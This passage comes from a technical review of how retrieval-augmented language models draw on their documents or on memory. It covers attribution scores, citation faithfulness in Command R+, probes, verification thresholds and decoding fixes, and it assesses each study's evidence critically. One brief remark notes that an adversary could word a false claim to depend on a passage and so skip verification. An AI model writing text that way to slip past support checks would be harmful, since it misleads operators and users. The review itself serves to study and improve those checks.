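The most direct evidence is that scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower after fine-tuning, as expected from the ceiling on the gap. TokenShapley's scores barely changed. It searches the context for similar wording instead of removing text from the prompt, so what the model has learned affects its scores less.

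### Telling seen passages from unseen ones

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores show which passages the fine-tuned model had already seen. They reasoned that removing a relevant passage should have little effect if the model knows its content. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as new to the model if it had more than an equal share of the total score, and as known if it had less. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they used a similar rule based on how well the model could answer without context.

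Half of the passages came from each collection, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. Varying the cut-off didn't help, since the AUCs were also close to 0.5.

This result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. The test kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the base model answered incorrectly. The fine-tuned model therefore needed none of the six passages, so an accurate measure of dependence might score them all near zero, and any ranking based on those scores would be noise.

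The labels have a similar weakness, because they record which collection a passage came from, and a held-out passage may repeat something the model learned in its original training. GPT-4o also chose passages for their relevance to the question, so a passage labelled as new may not contain the answer. The experiment shows that nobody can use these scores to tell whether a passage was in the training data, but not that the scores mismeasure how much the answer depended on the passage.

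### Whether a low score is a mistake

Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage that supports a correct answer should score high whether or not the model also knows the fact. They distinguish the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge it contains, and want scores to reflect the role of the knowledge. By that standard, a score that falls after fine-tuning is wrong.

By contrast, Cohen-Wang and colleagues think a statement the model writes from its training should not be attributed to the context. On that view, the score should fall, because the fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage.

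The second view is more convincing for methods that are meant to measure what caused an answer. A score that stayed the same after the model learned the fact would measure something closer to support, which a verifier can judge more directly. But the complaint is justified when people use the scores as evidence of support. A system that discards low-scoring passages may remove the text a reader needs to check the answer. Trinh and colleagues also point to SelfCite, a training method that uses attribution scores to reward a model's citations. This reward could be small when the model cites a passage that supports a well-known fact.

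A context attribution score near zero shows that the model would have given the same answer without the passage. It doesn't show that the model ignored the passage, because the model may have read the fact there even though it could also have recalled it.

Changing the passage can give a very different result from removing it. Suppose a guest asks which museum holds the *Mona Lisa*, and the model gives "the Louvre" these invented probabilities:

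| What the sheet says about the painting | Probability of "the Louvre" |
|---|---|
| It is in the Louvre | 0.98 |
| Nothing | 0.97 |
| It is in the Musée d'Orsay | 0.03 |

Removing the line lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.01, while replacing it with the false one lowers it by 3.49. The model can give this answer without the sheet, but if the sheet changed, its answer would change to match.

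Models often replace a correct answer from memory with a false one from the context. Jeripity Venkata took questions that each model had answered correctly with no document, reminded the model of its answer and showed it one sentence that contradicted it. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 93.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 56.6%.

Removing a true sentence from the prompt would probably have changed few of these answers, so a removal score would have been low. The test with a false sentence does not prove that the model used the true one, because a model might respond more strongly to a document that contradicts its memory than to one that agrees with it. But the test does show that a low removal score is poor evidence that a model would ignore its documents.

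### Citations for answers the model already had

When a RAG system cites its sources, a citation can make an answer recalled from the model's memory look as if it came from the document. Wallat and colleagues looked for signs of this post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them.

The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens each. Its citations attach to short pieces of text, two to four tokens on average, such as "Emperor Penguin". The experiment then had three steps:

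1. Take a phrase that the model had cited and append it to a different passage, without any other information about it.
2. Give the model the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
3. If the same phrase appears in the new answer, check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

A passage that contains "Emperor Penguin" only as a stray phrase doesn't support the claim that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin. Wallat and colleagues assumed that a model citing such a passage had chosen it by matching words rather than by identifying where the answer came from.

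The result depended heavily on which passage they altered. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% when they altered a passage that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% when they altered one that it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the new answers that repeated the original phrase, which made up just 63% to 70% of all new answers.

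The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That wording is too broad, because 57% is how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model may also still have cited the right passage alongside the altered one, since a phrase can have several citations.

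Some of those citations may have been reasonable, because a passage already relevant to the question might have supported part of the answer before the researchers added the phrase. The much lower rate for random passages fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the model matched words mainly in passages it already treated as relevant.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the answers came from memory. Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally rewrites it with them. It could have taken "Emperor Penguin" from one passage and carelessly cited another. To show that the citation followed an answer from memory, the researchers would also have had to ask each question without documents. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ sometimes chooses citations by superficial matching. However, Wallat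 and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited, and they tested only this model.

Whether such citations do harm depends on what the reader wants from them. A reader who wants to confirm that the Louvre has the *Mona Lisa* needs only a supporting source. The origin of the answer matters more when the documents are hard to interpret, as in law or medicine. Wallat and colleagues argue that readers in such cases may be unable to check the support easily and may take the citation as a sign that the model based its answer on the document.

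### Reading the source from internal states

The difference between reading a fact and recalling it may be visible inside a model even if the output looks the same. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise this difference from the model's hidden states.

To train the probe, Brink and colleagues needed answers whose source was certain. They picked out names of people, places and other entities from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, then used three different prompts to test whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. The model then completed a sentence such as "The town is called …". This produced between 24,000 and 27,000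 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The probe applies logistic regression to a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers. Its F1 score was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token the model generated and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers that read only the passage had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gave some clues but not enough to explain the result. Without further training, the probe also had accuracies between 0.92 and nearly 1 on two other question sets, one with passages containing the answers and one with no documents.

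These results cover cases where only one source was available, but a supported sentence may also be in the model's memory, so that the answer could come from either memory or the passage. Brink and colleagues tested this case with questions that the model could answer from either source, and the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. They conclude that models usually use the passage when both sources are available.

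That conclusion may be right, but there is no independent record of which source the model used in those cases. In the training data, the answer always appeared in the passage when the label was "context" and never when it was "memory", so the probe may have partly learned to detect whether the answer is in the prompt. When Brink and colleagues put a known answer into an unrelated passage, the probe's score fell to 0.724. That is still well above chance, so the probe detects more than the answer's presence, but the drop gives reason to doubt the 87.1%.

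Brink and colleagues also tested whether models make more errors when they rely on the wrong source. They gave the models known facts with random passages, where memory was the right source, and unknown facts with the correct passages, where the passage was. When the probe indicated that a model had relied on a random passage instead of memory, errors were up to about 70% more frequent. When it indicated that a model had relied on memory instead of a passage it needed, errors were about 30% more frequent. These increases are relative, so an error rate of 20% with the right source would rise to as much as 34% in the first case and about 26% in the second.

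The link between using the wrong source and answering wrongly may not be causal. A model that fails to recall a fact may use whatever the passage contains, and that failure would then explain both the wrong source and the wrong answer. Many answers were also wrong when the model used the right source. Each model needs its own probe, and the probe works best when the answer is a clear name.

#### Signs that a model has seen a document before

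*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), a method that compares a model's hidden states with and without a passage in the prompt. At each selected layer, CRM measures how far the last token's state moves in a particular direction. This gives 10 to 23 numbers per example, depending on the model. A logistic regression combines these numbers with a few measures of how the output changed.

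CRM predicts whether the passage was in the model's training data. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95. The best detectors based on the probability the model gave the passage's text had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60. The measures of change in the output were also weak, averaging 0.58. These included the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the passage, which is closely related to the dependence scores. So dependence scores may not always be much lower for documents in a model's training data, perhaps because models don't memorise everything they are trained on.

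The comparison with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.60 makes CRM look better than it is. A classifier that used only the model's final-layer state for the passage, without comparing two prompts, had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.83 and beat CRM on both Llama models. The paper also reports two very different AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of task, 0.778 in its main results and 0.957 in later comparisons.

The labels have a larger problem. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the "unseen" ones came from after February 2018. All the models date from 2024, so their training data could easily have included both. The classifier may have learned to tell older passages from newer ones.

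CRM also did well on a set of book extracts, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, but its AUCs fell to between 0.485 and 0.552 on a control set called MIMIR. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to the seen and unseen texts in MIMIR coming from different collections. That explanation is hard to accept, because such a difference should make the two groups easier to separate. The drop would make more sense if the groups in MIMIR were closely matched and CRM had relied on differences in date or subject in the other sets.

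Yu and colleagues stress that even a perfect version of CRM would not identify the source of an answer. A model may use a passage even though the same text was in its training data, or it may answer from memory when the passage is new. They describe CRM as a signal that future methods could build on, not a way to certify individual answers.

#### What ReDeEP found for known answers

Sun and colleagues compared hallucinated answers with supported answers to questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat could also answer without documents, according to GPT-4o. The model had documents in its prompt for both groups. The supported answers had higher context scores and lower knowledge scores than the hallucinated ones, so the model appeared to use the documents more when it could also answer without them.

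The comparison is between known answers and hallucinated ones, so it doesn't show that the model used the documents more for facts it knew than for facts it had to look up. Testing that would require a third group, supported answers that the model could not give on its own. The known answers may also have had high context scores just because they resembled the documents.

The comparison alone is weak evidence about where the answers came from. But Brink and colleagues' probe and Jeripity Venkata's test with false sentences support the same conclusion, and the three tests have different weaknesses. Together they make it plausible that models often take a fact from the documents even when they could have recalled it, and that many answers with low removal scores did draw on the documents.

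### When memory is the wrong source

Even when an answer is supported and true, it matters whether the model read it or recalled it if the fact can change or differs from case to case. Suppose the hotel has charged £14 for parking for years, and the assistant learned the price in training. Its answer is correct today, but if it is not reading the sheet, it will keep quoting £14 after the price rises. The same concern applies to medical records and legal deadlines, where more is at stake.

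The pandas example from Trinh and colleagues also involves a fact that varies. The passage correctly states that a programmer can use df.append() in version 1 of the library, but version 2 removed the function. An assistant that answers from memory without consulting the documentation for the right version may be correct for one user and wrong for another.

Brink and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer there were 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. No such rule existed, and the airline was liable for the misinformation. They argue that knowing where the answer came from would have prompted a check against the official policy. Knowing the source might also have helped the airline fix the problem, since an invented rule and a misread policy need different fixes.

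In these cases, the operator needs to know whether the answer would change if the document changed. A low removal score is not enough to determine this, as the *Mona Lisa* example shows. Tests with altered documents are more relevant, and they suggest that current models usually follow a document that contradicts their memory, with some important exceptions.

A model that answered from memory earlier in the conversation sometimes keeps its answer when a retrieved document contradicts it, especially if the fact is well known. In Jeripity Venkata's tests of this situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the document's answer for 95.3% of obscure facts but 71.7% of well-known ones. GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6% and 71.0%, respectively. A support bot that gives an old policy from memory in its first reply may therefore repeat it after a later search finds the new one.

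Facts that change may also be harder to correct because a model is more likely to keep its remembered answer when a document contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata cites an earlier study of questions that included changing and disputed facts. It found that how much a fact changes over time predicted resistance to documents better than the popularity of its subject did. Jeripity Venkata's own tests found no effect of how often people had edited a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. But those questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the edit counts covered the whole entry, not the fact in question.

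Instructions had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed a false sentence every time across 100 questions. When the models were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. An operator can therefore strongly influence whether a model answers from the document or from memory, at least when the document is a single clear sentence. Retrieved documents are longer and less direct, and Jeripity Venkata warns that results from artificial conflicts may not apply to them.

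### When the documents are the wrong source

The same reliance on the documents lowers accuracy when they are wrong. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports that a model answered 25.8% of questions correctly when it saw only the questions, but 8.1% when the prompt also included deliberately misleading text.

Irrelevant documents can also displace a correct answer from the model's memory. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments in which six models disregarded such answers in over 60% of cases when the prompt included a passage, relevant or not. Brink and colleagues' error figures also suggest that relying on an irrelevant passage leads to more errors than relying on memory when the passage is needed, though they tested the two conditions on different questions.

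*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a training method that teaches a model when to keep its own answer. During training, the model writes some answers from the question alone and others with the documents in the prompt. The method then makes the correct answers from memory more probable when the documents are present, so the model learns to give them despite misleading text. It also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, because documents are usually helpful and the model would otherwise learn to rely on them almost every time.

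After this training, accuracy on the misleading documents was 37.3%, compared with 19.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning with documents in every prompt. The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the documents were fully correct.

A dependence score will flag a model's correct answers more often as the model gets better at rejecting false documents, because a document that contradicts an answer can give that answer a negative likelihood gap.

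## What to do with a sentence that scores low

A low dependence score is a reason to check a sentence again. The strength of that reason depends on how rare unsupported sentences are, and the next step depends on whether the documents support the sentence.

### Base rates and the choice of threshold

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 sentences, 30 of them unsupported. A threshold on the dependence score catches 60% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. That makes 18 + 194 = 212 flagged sentences, of which 18, or about 8.5%, are unsupported. This is almost three times the overall rate of 3%, but a reviewer still reads about 11 supported sentences for each unsupported one. The other 12 unsupported sentences are among the 788 that aren't flagged.

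The same threshold looks much better on a test set with more errors. In Bouke's RAGTruth sample, 12.7% of the sentences are unsupported, so at the same two rates, about 30% of the flagged sentences would be unsupported. Bouke warns that an operator must set the threshold for live text, which is mostly supported.

The threshold should also depend on the cost of reviewing a sentence, c, and the cost of letting an unsupported one through, m. If reviewers never make mistakes, reviewing a sentence is worthwhile when its chance of being unsupported is greater than c/m. Reviewing all 212 flagged sentences would then cost 212c and prevent 18 misses, so it is worthwhile if m is more than about 12 times c.

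A looser threshold might catch 80% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flag 40% of the rest. It adds 200 sentences to the reviewer's list and catches six more errors, which is worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than doing about 33 more reviews. A detector with these two settings has an AUC of about 0.74, close to that of the likelihood gap on RAGTruth.

| Policy | Sentences reviewed | Unsupported sentences missed | Cheapest if one miss costs |
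|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 30 | Under 12 reviews |
| Strict threshold | 212 | 12 | 12 to 33 reviews |
| Loose threshold | 412 | 6 | 33 to 98 reviews |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | Over 98 reviews |

A hospital that summarises patient records probably should not accept the strict threshold, even if a hotel might, because one invented allergy could be far worse than 98 reviews.

These figures apply only if someone reads the flagged sentences. A system that deleted them automatically would remove 194 supported sentences along with 18 unsupported ones. Bouke therefore recommends using the score to decide which sentences to review first, and warns that filtering sentences without telling users can suppress correct statements and lead users to stop checking.

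### A cheap score, then a support check

A verifier can shorten the reviewer's list. The procedure has two steps:

1. Compute the likelihood gap for every sentence.
2. Give each low-scoring sentence to a verifier, together with the whole context, and ask whether the documents support it.

Suppose the verifier rejects 15 of the 18 unsupported sentences that the strict threshold flagged, and 19 of the 194 supported ones. The reviewer then reads 34 sentences instead of 212, and 44% of those 34 are unsupported. But the procedure has caught only half of the 30 unsupported sentences. If the verifier checked all 1,000 sentences with the same accuracy, it would reject 120, including 25 of the 30 unsupported ones.

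Whether the first step saves enough compute to justify those extra misses depends on the verifier. By Bouke's compute estimates, scoring every sentence with a small model and sending 21% of them to the 14-billion-parameter judge would take about 4,750 GFLOPs per sentence, compared with 20,376 for judging them all. With MiniCheck as the verifier, compute would fall only from 717 to about 580 GFLOPs per sentence. An operator who can use MiniCheck would do better to run it on every sentence and keep the large judge for doubtful cases.

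Bouke leaves such a cascade to future work. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes request-routing software that includes a related pipeline, HaluGate. It first filters out requests that need no fact-checking, such as brainstorming requests. Between 40% and 60% of all requests fall into this group. For the rest, a detector marks suspicious stretches of the answer, and an entailment model compares only those with the context. The first filter uses only the request, so it doesn't treat an answer's high dependence on the documents as a sign of safety.

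### What each combination of results warrants

| Dependence | Verifier's result | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Supported | The model read the fact in the documents | Keep |
| Low | Supported | The model knew the fact, the evidence is repeated, or the sentence follows from earlier text | Keep, and add a citation |
| Low | Not supported | The model invented the claim or recalled it from training | Search for a source, and remove the claim if there is none |
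| High | Not supported | The model misread a passage, or the claim shares the documents' topic | Review against the most influential passage, then correct or remove |
| Either | Unclear | The evidence is ambiguous or incomplete | Review, and withhold the sentence until then if an error could do harm |

The citation in the second row should point to the passage that the verifier found, even if the model did not use it.

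The third row includes true statements, such as "The Louvre closes on Tuesdays". *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of legal chatbots, points out that checking answers only against the retrieved documents can mislabel legitimate general knowledge as hallucinated. Its detector therefore retrieves twice as many documents before judging an answer, then rates the severity of the errors it flags and drops the trivial ones. If a second search finds no support for a claim, a system meant to answer only from its documents should remove the claim, while a general assistant could keep it with a note that the documents do not cover it.

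Removing a sentence can mean removing others that depend on it. If the assistant invented the £14 parking price, "Two days come to £28" has to be removed too. If the unsupported claim is the answer to the user's question, it is better to withhold the whole answer and say that the documents do not answer the question.

### Errors that never reach the second step

The fourth row of the table applies only to sentences that someone checks despite their high scores. In the two-step procedure, "Breakfast starts at 7 on Saturday" never reaches the verifier, because the sheet strongly influenced it. Bouke notes that an invented sentence on the documents' topic can skip verification in the same way, and that an adversary could word a false claim to depend on a passage.

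Every sentence should get a support check when missing an unsupported one would have serious consequences, or when the documents are easy to misread because they contain exceptions, conditions or several similar figures. If the budget doesn't allow that, a reasonable compromise is to check every sentence that contains a number, date or name, whatever its score.

### Checking a statement against the passages behind it

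Context attribution can also help the verifier by showing it where to look. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, whose contexts average 42 and 103 sentences. After the model had answered a question, the experiment had four steps:

1. ContextCite scored every sentence of the context, using 256 calls to the model.
2. The model merged the question and its short answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
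3. The model received only the highest-scoring sentences and had to reply yes or no to whether it could conclude that the statement was true. For HotpotQA, it received the full short documents containing those sentences.
4. The probability of "yes" became the verification score.

The baseline prompt contained the same question and the entire context. On both datasets, the scores from the selected passages had a substantially higher AUC for predicting whether the answer was correct. The paper shows the AUCs only in a graph.

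This check can catch misread passages. For the Saturday breakfast error, ContextCite should select the line with the opening hours, and a model given only that line is more likely to detect the mistake.

The experiment is limited evidence about support because it measured whether answers were correct, not whether the context supported them. It also had no comparison with passages chosen by a method that takes less compute, such as text similarity. Some or all of the gain may come from giving a small model less text. In a related test, Llama-3-8B was more accurate when it answered again using only the top-scoring passages, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that models have difficulty with long contexts.

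Checking a sentence against only its top-scoring passages works better for high-scoring sentences than for low-scoring ones. If the model learned a fact in training, all the passages may score near zero, and the top few could easily leave out the one that supports it. A low-scoring sentence needs to be checked against the whole context, or against passages that a search selects for their content.

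### Choosing better text during generation

Some methods try to prevent unsupported text instead of checking for it afterwards. Chuang and colleagues used Lookback Lens, their attention-based detector, to guide LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as it wrote. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each. The detector scores each continuation from its lookback ratios, and the system keeps the one most likely to be supported, repeating the process until the answer is complete.

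The detector was trained on summaries from CNN/DailyMail and tested on 1,000 articles from XSum, another news dataset. The share of summaries that GPT-4o judged free of hallucinations rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%.

Using the verifier trained on 731,000 examples to choose among the eight continuations worked equally well, at 59.0% and 74.2%. The benefit therefore doesn't require a measure of attention, and any scorer that recognises supported text well enough should help.

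The main drawback is that the model writes about eight times as much text as it keeps. The method also can't correct an error if all eight continuations contain one, and more than 41% of the guided summaries still had hallucinations. With a detector transferred to the 13-billion-parameter model, the gain on XSum was only 3.2 points, and changing the task as well left no significant gain.

### Changing the model's internal balance

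AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), the correction method of Sun and colleagues, changes the model's computation. It calculates ReDeEP's suspicion score at each token. If the score is above a threshold, AARF amplifies the output of the copying heads and reduces that of selected feed-forward layers. The respective multipliers were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly.

AARF generates the answer once, without sampling alternatives, and most of its extra time goes into computing the suspicion score. But it requires access to the model's internals.

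In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o rated AARF's answers more truthful than the unmodified model's. This evidence is weak because the prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline" and always presented them in the same order. A judge can favour an answer for its label or position, so a fair test would hide the labels and swap the order.

Later methods also try to avoid sampling many candidates. *COMPASS* (2025) continuously estimates how much the model relies on the context and uses a feedback controller to adjust the model's attention heads. The paper reports fewer hallucinations in a single pass and describes the method as competitive with Lookback Lens.

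Huang and colleagues use their attention classifier to find the document tokens the model seems to be using, then raise the probability of those tokens, more so when the model is uncertain. They do this only for tokens already among the model's ten most likely choices. Across seven question sets, average accuracy rose from 46.6% to 59.5% for the base version of Mistral-7B, but only from 57.0% to 59.0% for the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use. On one set, TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 74.6% to 73.0% for the 13B version. The context always contained the right answer in these tests, so they don't measure how well the method works when the documents are misleading.

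Another approach adjusts single features inside the model. Xiong and colleagues found one that became active before the model invented a time or number. When they set it to a high value, the model wrote "in an unspecified time frame" instead. Other features became active only during or after the error, too late to prevent it.

### When pushing towards the documents does harm

Context-aware decoding (CAD) is the most direct way to make a model follow its documents. It computes each possible next token's probability with and without the context, then scores the token as

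log p(with context) + α × [log p(with context) − log p(without context)]

The term in brackets is the difference that the likelihood gap averages over a sentence, and α sets how much weight it gets. A token that is about as likely without the context gets almost no boost, so CAD can replace a correct answer that the model learned in training with a wrong one.

Suppose the hotel's sheet says that the Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa* and also mentions the Musée d'Orsay. With the sheet, the model gives "Louvre" a probability of 0.90 and "Orsay" 0.10. Without it, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01, with the rest spread over other tokens. If α is 1, the new weights are 0.90²/0.97 ≈ 0.84 for "Louvre" and 0.10²/0.01 = 1 for "Orsay". After normalization, "Orsay" has a 54% chance, although the sheet supports "Louvre".

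*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) measured this harm in six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On passages altered to contradict what the models knew, CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points. On ordinary passages, it lowered the score by 2.1 points and turned 12.2% of initially correct answers into errors. Among answers that appeared in the passage, losses were larger when the model gave the answer a higher probability without the passage, as the formula predicts.

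Accept-or-Repair checks whether the passage supports an answer before changing it. It keeps an answer whose words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it generates up to two replacements with methods like context-aware decoding and accepts the first that passes the check. It also rejects a replacement that repeats the model's answer from memory when the passage favours a different one. Scores rose by 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, where only 4 of 24,639 correct answers became wrong. The method processed 1.71 times as many tokens as normal sampling.

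This is good evidence for checking support before repairing an answer, at least when answers are short. The word-matching check would still miss some misreadings. For example, it would accept "7" as the Saturday breakfast time because the number appears on the sheet.

Documents can displace a correct answer even without CAD. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) tested models with documents on questions the models had answered correctly without them. One model correctly dated the normalisation of US relations with China to 1 January 1979, then changed its answer to 1978 when given a passage that mentioned an announcement that year. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 also lost accuracy when given such passages.

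Tao and Agrawal's method, NWCAD, keeps the model's own next token when its prediction depends little on the context and the model is confident without it. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, NWCAD avoided harm on ordinary passages but raised the score on altered ones by only 0.3 points.

Instructions can do similar damage. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model told to answer only from the context was about six points less accurate than with no context, though the two conditions necessarily used different instructions. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer any of the 147 questions.

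When the retrieved documents are irrelevant, a hotel assistant that must quote the sheet should decline to answer, but a general assistant that declines loses correct answers. *When Context Misleads* (2026) therefore tests its decoding method under two instructions, one to follow the context strictly and one to prefer the factually correct answer when the context conflicts with world knowledge. An operator has to choose between these aims before deciding whether pushing the model towards the documents is an improvement.

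### Working with a hosted model

Many operators use a model through an interface that returns only text. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews correction methods and classifies them by the access they need. The table applies that classification to the methods above and to those for measuring dependence.

| Access to the model | What an operator can run |
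|---|---|
| Text only | A verifier on the finished answer; a new search followed by revision; repeated questions with altered documents |
| Probabilities for a supplied text | Also the likelihood gap and ContextCite |
| Full next-token scores at every step | Also CAD and NWCAD |
| Attention and internal states | Also Lookback Lens guided decoding, AARF, COMPASS and the method of Huang and colleagues |

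Tao and Agrawal could not run NWCAD or CAD on the two GPT-5 models because the models' interface does not provide the scores these methods need. Answers from such models can still be revised after they are written. RARR, a method in Huang's review, searches for evidence on each claim in a draft and rewrites the claims that conflict with that evidence, but the rewriting can change the answer's intended meaning. CoVe, another method in the review, has the model write and answer questions that test its draft, but those answers may repeat the same mistaken knowledge.

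An operator can also ask a hosted model for several complete answers and use a verifier to choose the best. This is coarser than choosing among eight continuations and probably helps less, because every complete answer may contain a different error.

The two-step procedure also works on a hosted model's answers if an open model computes the likelihood gap, but the gap then measures the open model's dependence on the context rather than the hosted model's. The support check is unchanged.

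An operator can test whether the hosted model itself relies on the documents by changing a fact in them and asking again to see whether the answer changes too. The operator has to repeat the test several times because answers vary between runs, so the test is better suited to a few important facts than to every sentence.
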